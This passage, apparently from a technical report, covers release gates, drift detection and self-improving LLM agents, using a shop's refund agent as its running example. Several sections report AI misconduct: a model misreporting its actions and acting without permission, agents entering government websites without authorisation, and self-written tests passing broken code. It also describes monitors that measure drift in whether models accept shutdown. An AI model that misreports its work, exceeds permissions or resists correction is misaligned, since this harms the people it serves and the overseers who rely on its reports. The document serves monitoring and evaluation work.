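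Across the versions of the card-delivery agent, lower failure rates in offline tests went with higher customer satisfaction. The two versions with the largest offline improvements, 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction, and one with almost no offline improvement had almost no gain. This supports using the offline suite as a release gate. But the team deployed only versions that looked promising offline, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked some of the rejected ones. The correlation also comes from about ten versions that differed greatly in what they could do, so it is little evidence that the suite can detect a fault as small as the 40-word rule.

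### The Claude Code incident

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. These changes did not affect the model itself or its API.

| Change | In effect | Affected use |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, at the default setting |
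| Bug that kept clearing earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | The same models, in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, so the company made it the default. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices telling users they could change the setting, but most kept the default, and the company eventually reversed its decision. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the company's evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems. In this case, though, the evaluations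 did measure a drop in quality, and the company misjudged how much users would mind it.

The second change was meant to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. After an hour's pause, the stored copy of the processed conversation expires, and the server has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic therefore changed the program to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after such a pause. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn. The agent had less and less record of its reasoning, and became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the server from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

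The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change and the other code repositories needed for context, and the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

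The third change resembles the shop's 40-word rule. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a prompt instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction. Repeated runs of an unchanged agent can differ by that much, so a single run could easily miss such a drop.

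### Why the overlap looked like random variation

Each change affected different users at different times. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. Someone who left a session idle over a long lunch would have seen the agent become forgetful from March 26. When Anthropic restored the old effort setting on April 7, the bug was still active, so complaints could continue and suggest that the effort setting had not been a cause. Six days after the company fixed the bug, the instruction to be brief gave users a new reason to complain. Anthropic says it struggled at first to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

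An average can hide such a fault. If the refund agent's pass rate falls from 90% to 60% on refunds above $200, which make up 5% of conversations, its overall pass rate falls by only 1.5 points. By the formula for two estimated pass rates, the shop would need about 7,300 conversations per version to detect that drop reliably. If it looked only at refunds above $200, it would need about 31 per version, which it would find among roughly 630 ordinary conversations.

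The difficulty is knowing which group to examine. The shop can tag every trace with features that might matter, such as the refund amount, the length of any pause, the model and the experiments in progress. It can then compare versions within each group, correcting for the number of comparisons. Traces can also show a change in behaviour before anyone knows its cause. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first.

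Anthropic announced remedies for each weakness. More of its staff will use the same build as the public, and its automated reviewer will see more of the related code. For every change to Claude Code's system prompt, Anthropic will run a broad test suite on each model and test the effect of removing individual lines. Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also be released gradually, with a soak period in which problems can surface before the release widens. A gradual release might have exposed the caching bug through its cost, if engineers had compared resumed sessions separately. It would have helped less with the brevity instruction, which did little harm and was in effect for only four days.

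### A gate that stopped a whole model

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than the company's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

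In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, Beaumont (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out safeguards in stages, from isolated research environments through internal use to public release.

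A gate based on average capability would have let this model through. The shop would have had good reason to welcome the decision to withhold it, because an agent that exceeds its permissions might pay before asking a supervisor, and one that misreports its actions might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't. The shop would still need to run its own suite on any model that a vendor releases.

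### Cost and speed

The main objection to thorough gates is that they make each change slow and expensive. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires 214 runs of the new version. At $0.50 and five minutes per run, these cost $107 and take about an hour with 20 running at once. Testing each of 50 tasks separately would cost about $12,000. Anand and colleagues' runs of AEVAL took between 29 and 67 minutes, and those with the GPT-based agent used 12.4 million tokens on average.

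Much of this cost is avoidable. Between 95% and 97% of AEVAL's input tokens came from a cache, which cut the cost of repeating a test to about a tenth. AgentEval's small suite of ten cases takes less than five minutes and must pass before the full suite starts, which cut the cost of testing during development by 80%. Teams that adopted it ran 3.4 times as many evaluations per development cycle, so a cheap early stage may lead to more testing overall. Evaluation by people, the usual alternative, also costs money. In Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues' *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of the agents in live use depended mainly on it.

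Teams can also save money by testing only the part that changed, but this is riskier. Gupta and colleagues say that a fix to one step of a routine doesn't require a new test of the entire prompt. Anthropic adopted the opposite policy after one instruction about length made its agent worse at coding. The 40-word rule supports Anthropic's policy, since a developer who tested only replies to customers would have approved the rule. A safer way to save money is to choose test stages according to the harm a mistake could do. An agent that only drafts replies for staff can skip stages that an agent with access to payments needs.

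Speed matters most when the change is a repair. If the refund agent is paying customers twice, the shop shouldn't wait for the full test suite to run before it acts. It can disable the refund tool or return to a version that has already passed the tests, then test the repair once the duplicate refunds have stopped.

Lack of traffic is harder to solve. With 1,000 conversations a day, a 1% release reaches ten customers a day, and the new version handles a refund above $200 about once every two days. The shop would need two months to collect 31 such refunds. Sending half of all customers to the new version would cut this to little more than a day, but would expose far more customers to any fault. Simulated customers could supply as many of these refunds within an hour, provided the simulated supervisor refuses poorly explained requests as readily as a real one.

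## Detecting drift in a deployed agent

A release gate tests deliberate changes. The refund agent can also get worse when the shop releases nothing, because its vendor, its tools, its customers and its own notes keep changing. The shop then has to notice the decline, rule out chance and find the cause.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | Example | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
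| The provider changes the model | The agent starts asking for a photograph before every refund | Stored test conversations, rerun with the recorded tool results and notes, lead to different decisions |
| The team changes the harness | An edit to the prompt drops the damage check | A hash in the manifest changes just before the behaviour does |
| Customers or data change | Returns of espresso machines surge in January | The mix of complaints shifts, but the pass rate for each kind of complaint holds steady |
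| A tool changes | `lookup_order` starts to report prices in cents | The same call to the tool returns a different value or format |
| Memory accumulates | False notes about kettles pile up | Tests pass with an old copy of the notes and fail with the current one |

Most of these signals come from reruns that change only one part. Changes in customers are the exception, because a different mix of complaints can lower the average pass rate even when the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent passes 90% of conversations about small refunds and 70% of those about refunds above $200. If the share of large refunds rises from 5% to 30%, the overall pass rate falls from 89% to 84%.

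The team's own changes are the easiest to detect. *KYA* (2026) describes a system that hashes 18 settings that affect an agent's policy, such as its prompt, tools and access level, and alerts an operator when one changes. It explicitly excludes drift in the provider's model, the tools' environment and the documents the agent retrieves. For those, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging the distribution of users' inputs, the version of the retrieval index and any sign that the provider has changed the model or its host. It also suggests an alert for when user satisfaction is high but policy violations are rising, as would happen if an agent paid every refund without checking for damage.

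A team can monitor tools by repeating the same calls and comparing the results. *ProbeID* (2026) did this for 77 days and found ten tools whose results had changed, but three of the changes came from the measuring setup. In one of these cases, the tool lists the folders it may access, and the folders on the researchers' machine had changed. Another tool differed from its reference at every check because it reports current conditions. The shop should therefore check that order lookups keep the same format and that a few old orders return the same values, but expect today's stock levels to differ.

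A skill can also become outdated when a tool changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests detectors on changes such as a moved address or a new login method, using 174 artificial changes and 107 real ones from registries and changelogs. Its benchmark includes cases where only harmless text has changed, so a detector can't score well by reporting every edit.

The timing of a change is another clue to its cause. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months and found abrupt changes from March to April and from June to July, with little movement in between. In the first, ChatGPT's score on questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 58% to 48%. A provider's update would produce a sudden change like this, whereas accumulating notes are more likely to cause a gradual one. Causes can also overlap, as they did in the Claude Code incident, so the shop should rerun its tests for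 each possible cause even after finding one.

### Comparing two versions on the same requests

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of drift between two consecutive versions of a system:

D = probability that version t and version t + 1 choose different outcomes on the same request

The outcomes are broad types, which for the refund agent might be to pay, ask for a photograph, ask a supervisor or refuse. A team estimates D on a fixed set of requests. Abbas and colleagues point out that a different outcome may be an improvement, and that D misses any change within one type of outcome. If the new version refunds order 4471 where the old one refunded 4417, D is zero because both chose to pay.

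A third problem is that an agent's decisions can vary by chance. As with reworded complaints, if an agent pays immediately in 90% of runs and otherwise asks for a photograph, two runs of the same version will differ 18% of the time. A new version that pays immediately in 80% of runs will differ from the old one 26% of the time. But a new version that always pays immediately will differ from the old one only 10% of the time, which is less often than two runs of the old version differ from each other.

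The shop therefore needs a null test, which measures how much two samples from an unchanged system differ. With two possible outcomes, and with p and q as the two versions' rates of immediate payment,

disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions = (p − q)²

In both examples the payment rate moved by ten points but the excess disagreement was only one point, so comparing the payment rates directly would be more sensitive. Disagreement is more useful when some requests change from payment to refusal and others from refusal to payment, because the overall rate may then stay the same.

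### Hosted models that changed

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in one experiment included a null test, running the same version twice. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. Between two runs of the same version, the March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version 7.0%, so chance can explain only a small part of the 27%.

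Other results from the same study show why one score is not enough. On a US medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. The new version corrected many old mistakes but made slightly more new ones, although some of the changes may have been random. On coding problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. With those marks removed, 70% of its answers were correct, up from 52% in March. A harness built for plain code would have failed even though the model had become better at coding.

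An agent that searched Wikipedia improved between GPT-4's March and June versions. The March version often failed to follow the format that the agent's code required, and the agent answered only 1.2% of questions correctly. With the June version, it answered 37.8% correctly.

Those were separate versions that customers could choose between. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested `gpt-5-chat-latest`, a name that OpenAI could point to a newer model. The study simulated long conversations with users who held delusional or conspiratorial beliefs, and a judge scored how often the model encouraged those beliefs or pushed back. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, under the same name, that ratio was roughly reversed.

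GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same over those two months. A change in the test procedure would probably have affected both models, so it is a less likely explanation. However, the comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and the August data came from an earlier project. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through the programming interface than on the ChatGPT website, so a team should send its test questions by the same route as its customers' messages.

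### An instrument with a stated precision

None of these studies reports how small a change it could have detected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) borrows a method from laboratory measurement to supply this figure. A laboratory checks a scale's readings against each other and against known weights, then states the smallest difference the scale can detect.

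The instrument measures a model's disposition, its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways. One set of questions tests whether the model declines access or resources that its task doesn't need, and a second tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Both sets have 30 questions in six wordings. A third set has 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model labels each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned replies.

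Calibration includes a null test, in which every model answers every question twice. On the first set of questions, the two samples typically differed by about three percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. When Kaplan broke down the variability by source, the labelling model contributed only 2% to 16%, and most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better labelling model.

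The smallest detectable drift is the change the test would find 80% of the time at a 5% significance level. It equals 2.8 standard errors, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The smallest detectable drift was about 3 points at best, for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer about resources. It was 6.5 to 11 points for models with more variable answers, and 11 to 23 points for the small set of harmful requests. When Kaplan finds no drift, the result comes with a bound on how much could have gone unnoticed.

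The reference cases are models that Kaplan deliberately made worse. Kaplan trained each one on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share with subtly harmful answers. Comparing each model with one trained only on correct answers separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of the extra training. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on the questions about resources.

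| Harmful share of training answers | Drift with reasoning on | Drift with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers would have passed the test, even though its behaviour had shifted by 30 points with reasoning off. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. A team that tests its agent at one reasoning setting and later lowers it to save money could therefore expose drift that its tests missed.

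A single overall score can also miss drift in one kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run across seven kinds, the overall score of the model trained entirely on harmful answers did not clearly change, but its score on the questions about resources fell by about 18 points.

A customer of a hosted model could use the instrument if the vendor allows reasoning to be switched off, because it only requires sending questions to the model, not access to its weights. But Kaplan tested only two small open models, not closed models or providers' updates. Readings of one unchanged model also varied by up to about three points between servers, which is as large as the smallest detectable drift. A team should therefore repeat its null test on different days and servers, since two samples taken minutes apart would miss this variation.

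The shop could calibrate its own tests without training a model. It could use a version whose prompt lacks the damage check to answer 10% of its test conversations, then 25%, and see at which share its monitoring detects the change. It would need far more data to detect changes in rare behaviour. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

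### A running score for live conversations

To find out whether real customers are getting worse service, which fixed questions can't show, the shop can score live conversations and track the scores on a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, a method from the 1950s. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists CUSUM among the classical tools for monitoring deployed learning systems.

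Suppose the agent normally passes 90% of conversations and the shop wants to know if the rate falls to 80%. As in the sequential test for comparing versions, each failure adds 0.693 to the score and each pass subtracts 0.118. The score never goes below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it reaches 4. Starting from zero, one failure followed by six passes returns the score to zero, while six failures in a row raise it to 4.16 and trigger the alarm.

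The floor at zero prevents past success from hiding a new problem. Without it, 1,000 conversations at the normal pass rate would lower the score to about −37. If the pass rate then fell to 80%, the score would take more than 800 further conversations to return to zero.

At a pass rate of 80%, each conversation raises the score by an average of 0.044. Dividing 4 by 0.044 suggests a delay of about 90 conversations, but the floor shortens the average to about 75. A fall to 50% takes only about 15 conversations to detect, and a fall to 85% takes about 200. The shop can trade a longer delay for fewer false alarms by raising the alarm level:

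| Alarm level | Average conversations between false alarms | Average conversations to detect a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 630 | 53 |
| 4 | 1,900 | 75 |
| 5 | 5,300 | 97 |
| 7 | 40,000 | 140 |

If the shop can score all 1,000 of its daily conversations, an alarm level of 4 would produce a false alarm about every two days. A level of 7 would produce one about every 40 days and still detect the fall within a few hours. If people score only 50 conversations a day, a level of 4 makes more sense. It would produce a false alarm about every five weeks and take a day and a half to detect the fall.

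These figures are correct only if the shop knows the normal pass rate. If it is really 88% rather than 90%, an alarm level of 4 will produce a false alarm about once every 600 conversations. The conversations must also be independent, so an outage in the payment system could set off an alarm by causing a cluster of failures.

When an alarm sounds, the last time the score was at zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began. The shop can compare that time with its manifest, vendor's changelog and tool logs. Xie suggests responses ranging from human review to falling back on another system or suspending one feature. A confirmed change may invalidate the judge's calibration.

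### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The shop may not know for two weeks whether a customer is satisfied. If the success rate dropped from 90% to 80% at 1,000 conversations a day, about 1,400 extra conversations would fail before the first outcome from after the drop reached the chart.

Delayed outcomes can also bias the chart. If the shop counts every conversation as a pass until someone complains, the latest results always look too good. If it waits two weeks before counting a pass but records each complaint immediately, the latest results look too bad. It can avoid both errors by scoring conversations in the order they took place, each after the same waiting period.

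Some outcomes are never reported. Suppose only one in three customers with a bad outcome complains. When the true pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, complaints rise from 3.3% to 6.7% of conversations. A chart built for failure rates of 10% and 20% would almost never sound an alarm, because even the higher complaint rate is below the 10% it treats as normal. A chart rebuilt for the complaint rates would detect the change, but only after about 250 conversations instead of 75. It would also fail if the agent became better at discouraging complaints, so people should still review a random sample of conversations without complaints.

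### Signals that stand in for outcomes

When a team can't observe outcomes, it can monitor the agent's steps instead. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses records of these steps to detect loops, repeated tool errors and similar failures during a run. Its detector, trained only on healthy runs, found 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate in an evaluation of 2,823 runs. If those rates held for the refund agent, a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% would raise the share of flagged runs from 11.6% to 18.2%. A CUSUM chart of the flags would detect the drop after about 170 runs. However, changes in the agent could also change the detector's accuracy, which would distort the share of flagged runs.

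Tool-use frequencies can reveal a change that breaks no rule. The refund agent might stop asking for photographs without exceeding its refund limit. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) recorded 50 normal steps of a small automated workflow and then changed its pattern of tool use for 200 steps. Its measure of drift passed the alert level nine steps after the change, while the rule checks reported nothing. One short trace with a deliberate change gives little idea of how often the method would raise false alarms in months of ordinary use.

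A third proxy is embedding distance. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's framework, a monitor measures the distance between the average embedding of 500 approved samples of an agent's written reasoning and the average embedding of the agent's latest 100 samples. It is hard to decide how large a distance is normal.

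A null test should use the same sample sizes as the real comparison, which here are 500 approved samples and 100 others. In one simulation, the null test instead split the 500 approved samples into two halves and measured the distance between them. This set the threshold so low that the monitor flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time. The noise in the split is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, but in the real comparison it is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, because an average of 100 samples is noisier than an average of 250. When the null test drew samples of 500 and 100, the monitor cleared all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven altered ones. The data were artificial and the alterations large, so the result supports the correction to the null test more than the proxy itself. The team also has to rebuild the baseline whenever the provider changes the model, and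 an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Chunxiao Wang's *Nautilus Compass* (2026) uses embeddings to monitor coding agents whose models are closed. The system compares each message from the user with example sentences that describe good and bad working habits. Wang reports an AUC of 0.92 on artificial messages and 0.83 on real sessions that a language model had labelled. (AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) Results depended heavily on how the examples were worded. Rewriting general maxims as specific first-person statements raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79. The system scores only what users write, so on its own it could not detect that the shop's agent had started to refuse valid refunds.

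Fixed test questions isolate a change in the model better than these proxies do. However, they don't show how the agent handles new kinds of customers, and they show the effect of accumulated notes only if the test loads those notes. The shop could use the proxies to choose suspicious conversations for people to read, and estimate the pass rate from a separate random sample. Using only the suspicious conversations for the estimate would make the agent look worse than it is.

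### A baseline for an agent that is meant to change

The refund agent writes notes to handle later conversations better. If it has noted that photographs of one kettle never show the fault, it may rightly stop asking for them. A monitor with a fixed baseline would report this change as drift. Helm and colleagues, whose work on control charts for groups of agents is cited by Xie, warn that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn.

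A baseline that moves with the agent can hide a slow decline. Suppose the pass rate falls by half a percentage point a week and the shop scores 500 conversations each week. The difference between consecutive weeks has a standard error of about two points, so a weekly comparison will rarely detect the decline. After 20 weeks the pass rate has fallen by ten points, which a comparison with the first week would easily detect.

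*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points to drift detection that takes the agent's goal into account to separate legitimate adaptation from suspicious shifts. The shop could set a fixed standard for results and limits, such as correct payments and approvals above $200, and an adjustable one for methods, such as how often the agent asks for a photograph. Someone would approve each new baseline for methods, and the shop would keep the old ones for comparison.

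The shop could also run a second copy of the agent with its notes frozen and send it a small random share of customers. If only the learning copy gets worse, the notes are probably the cause, but if both get worse, the cause is probably something else. If the learning copy does better than the frozen one, its changes from the old baseline are worth keeping. The frozen copy's behaviour can still change when the vendor's model or the shop's tools do, so it can isolate the effect of the notes but can't serve as a permanent standard.

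## Agents that change their own prompts, skills and code

Each note the refund agent writes slightly changes its later behaviour. A self-improving agent uses its own experience to make larger lasting changes to its memory, skills, prompts, harness or model. If the shop lets its agent review the week's failed conversations every Sunday and rewrite its skill for damaged goods, the agent is doing part of the developers' job. The shop then has to decide how much of the checking the agent should do too.

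### The improvement loop

The loop has five steps: run, diagnose, propose a change, test it, and keep or discard it. The agent handles a set of complaints while the harness records traces. A model reads the failures and finds, for example, that the agent often picks the wrong order when a customer has two. It proposes adding a line to the skill that tells the agent to confirm the order number first. The harness runs the changed agent on test conversations, and the new skill replaces the old one only if the results meet an acceptance rule. The next round starts from whichever version was kept.

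| What changes | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note that one kettle model often leaks | Runs that retrieve the note |
| Skill | A new step for damaged goods | Conversations that load the skill |
| Prompt | An instruction to confirm the order number | Every conversation |
| Harness code | A check that compares order numbers | Every run that reaches the check |
| Model weights | Further training on successful conversations | Potentially every decision the model makes |

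Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that changes to an agent's prompts, code and other parts outside the model are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights. They also trace self-improvement back several decades. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but its user had to judge the results and remove bad rules by hand. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, described the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only when it can prove that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Nobody knows how to prove that a new prompt will improve a language model's decisions, so recent systems rely on tests.

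### Three coding agents from 2025

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead of proofs to judge an agent's changes to its own code. The system starts with a simple coding agent and keeps an archive of working versions. In each round it picks a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version studies one of its failures and edits its own code. Low-scoring versions can stay in the archive because their descendants may score higher. After 80 rounds with the same underlying language model, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

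*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) changed how the search picks a version to build on. The researchers had found that a version's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so their system scores each version by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose version A passes 80 of 100 tests and its descendants pass 150 of 200, for a pooled rate of 77%. Version B passes 76 of 100, but its descendants pass 170 of 200, which brings its pooled rate to 82%. The system would tend to build on B. With GPT-5-mini as its model, the resulting agent solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

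*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with little more than a command line and writes its own tools while it works on an issue, with no separate search. With the strongest models of late 2025, it solved more than 75% of SWE-bench Verified. Because it writes the tools for the issue at hand, the agent changes only within a run, and the next run starts from the same simple agent.

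SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of such systems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The rise from 20% to 50% is still informative because the model was the same before and after, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on new problems.

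Newer systems use harder benchmarks. *TransHarness* (November 2026) reports the best results so far on two of them, DeepSWE v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1. It runs an agent on a separate set of tasks, uses the traces to generate and select changes to the harness, and then tests the changed agent on the benchmarks. This avoids a weakness of several earlier systems, which chose their best version using the same benchmark on which they reported their final score.

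### When a change becomes permanent

Systems that revise agents differ in what a change must pass before they keep it.

| System | What it changes | Acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|
| SkillForge | Skill documents | Commits the edited documents, with no separate test gate described |
| SelfHeal | An agent's code | Returns a repair once a critic accepts it, or after the third attempt even if the critic rejects it |
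| LLM-as-Code | Generated functions | Accepts a function once it passes the tests of the code that calls it |
| TRIAGE | Prompt, hooks, memory and tools | Compares an edit's predicted effects with the next round's results, then keeps or reverts it |

*SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba Cloud that revises the skills of agents that draft replies to technical support tickets. The system sorts each poor reply by type of failure: knowledge, tool use, questions to the customer, or style. One model traces the most common failures to particular sections of the skill, and another edits those sections. The researchers fed the system three successive batches of old tickets and tested it on a later, unseen batch. When the system started from skills written by experts, the share of replies that a judge found consistent with the experts' real replies rose by 11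 percentage points over three rounds.

The missing gate looks harmless from that result, but engineers also review each reply before a customer sees it. Nobody reviews the refund agent's payments under $200, so a bad edit to its skill would cost money immediately. Liu, Luo and colleagues also cite the SkillsBench benchmark, where skills written by people raised success rates by an average of 16.2 points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves gave no benefit.

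*SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) describes a system that repairs ordinary bugs in agents. To build it, the researchers studied 930 reported bugs and how developers fixed them. Only 5–7% of the fixes changed a prompt. More often, developers added a missing step, supplied an argument or changed the version of a library. One model uses rules drawn from these cases to propose a repair, and a second model criticises it. The second model reads the code and checks how it uses libraries, but does not run it. Ge and colleagues therefore point out that an accepted repair still needs an executable test before release. Islam and colleagues evaluated SelfHeal on 37 bugs and found that it did better than earlier repair systems.

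*LLM-as-Code* (2026) treats a generated function like any other code, so it must pass tests before it becomes part of the program. Ge and colleagues say the paper's experiment on operating graphical interfaces does not test this part of the design. Similarly, in *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (2026), when a user asks for a function that the software lacks, a model writes it and the system tests it in a separate process before adding it to the running program.

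Such a gate is only as good as its tests, and the agent that wrote the code may also have written the tests. Roy (2026) reports in *The Kitchen Loop* that 38 unit tests passed for a feature that did not work at all. Roy's system, which mostly develops ordinary software products, therefore gives a fresh evaluator a sealed list of things to try and no information about the implementation. It also checks real outcomes, such as whether an account balance changed, and pauses the loop when quality declines. In seven weeks it merged 1,094 changes and its regression tests detected no regressions, though there may have been some that the tests didn't cover.

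Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, built TRIAGE, which requires a prediction with each edit. For the refund agent, an edit might add a check that compares order numbers. The prediction might be that the two failed tests about customers with several orders will now pass, and that a test in which the customer mistypes the number may start to fail. The next round tests the prediction. If the diagnosis was wrong, the prediction will usually be wrong too, and the system will have wasted one round. A single round can still mislead, because a test that passes half the time at random could pass as predicted even if the edit did nothing.

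### The best of fifty equal versions

Testing many changes and keeping the one with the highest score biases that score upward. Suppose a program rewords the refund agent's prompt in 50 ways, none of which changes its true pass rate of 80%, and the shop tests each version on 100 tasks. The standard error of one score is 4 points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. The highest of 50 scores is typically a little more than two standard errors above the true rate, so the winner will score nearly 89% on average. The shop will think the agent has improved by almost nine points, although its true pass rate is still 80%. With 500 versions, the winner would score about 91%.

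One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when testing more versions. If the shop tested a single new version against a known pass rate of 80%, a score of 87 out of 100 would be significant at the 5% level. With 50 versions whose true pass rate is still 80%, at least one will reach 87 about 91% of the time. Dividing the 5% threshold by 50 raises the required score to 92 and lowers the chance of a false success to about 4%. But this makes real improvements hard to detect. A version with a true pass rate of 90% would score 92 or more only 32% of the time.

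A held-out suite, which the search never uses, works better here. The shop picks the version that scores best on the first 100 tasks, then tests only that version on 100 new ones. Because this is a single comparison, 87 passes are again enough, and a version with a true pass rate of 90% will reach that score 88% of the time.

The held-out suite loses this advantage if the shop uses it every Sunday. After 20 rounds of useless changes, the chance that at least one has passed is about 62%. The shop could require 91 passes in each round, which limits the total risk over 20 rounds to about 5%. It could also regularly replace the tasks with recent complaints. Either way, it has to count every version the agent tried, including the discarded ones, because a lucky result would look convincing in a log of only the versions it kept.

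Luck can also let harmful changes through. Suppose the rule is to keep a change if the new version scores at least as well as the current one on 100 tasks. If the two scores vary independently, a change that lowers the true pass rate from 80% to 78% will be kept about 40% of the time. Several such changes in a row could harm the shop more than one obvious regression, which the shop would probably catch.

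### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic changes to a harness help an agent more than extra attempts do. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. With the original harness, the models solved 68.2% of tasks on average. After five rounds of changes guided only by the agent's own judgement, they solved 67.4%. When the models kept the original harness but tried each task five times and picked the answer they judged best, they solved 72.3%.

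The harness evolved using the benchmark's tests as feedback solved 69.7% of tasks in one attempt. The original harness solved 82.0% when the tests were used to select among five attempts. This comparison is unfair to the evolved harness because it had only one final attempt. When the tests were used to select among its attempts too, it solved 79.0%, still less than the original harness. Evolution brought limited gains on tasks not used in the search.

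The refund agent can't take back a bad payment, so it could use repetition only to draft several decisions and choose one before acting. Repetition also costs five times as much on every task, whereas the shop pays for a better harness once. Wang and colleagues found that changing the harness did help in long games that give detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, one set of these games, adapting the harness to each game improved results by 80% over repeated refinement with a fixed harness.

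Yang and colleagues obtained more favourable results with TRIAGE on software repairs in eight programming languages. They let TRIAGE learn from 20 tasks in each language, then tested the result on 50 others. It improved on its minimal starting harness in most of the 24 combinations of language and model, and matched or beat a popular hand-built harness in 14. It gained almost nothing in Python, or with GPT-5-mini in any language.

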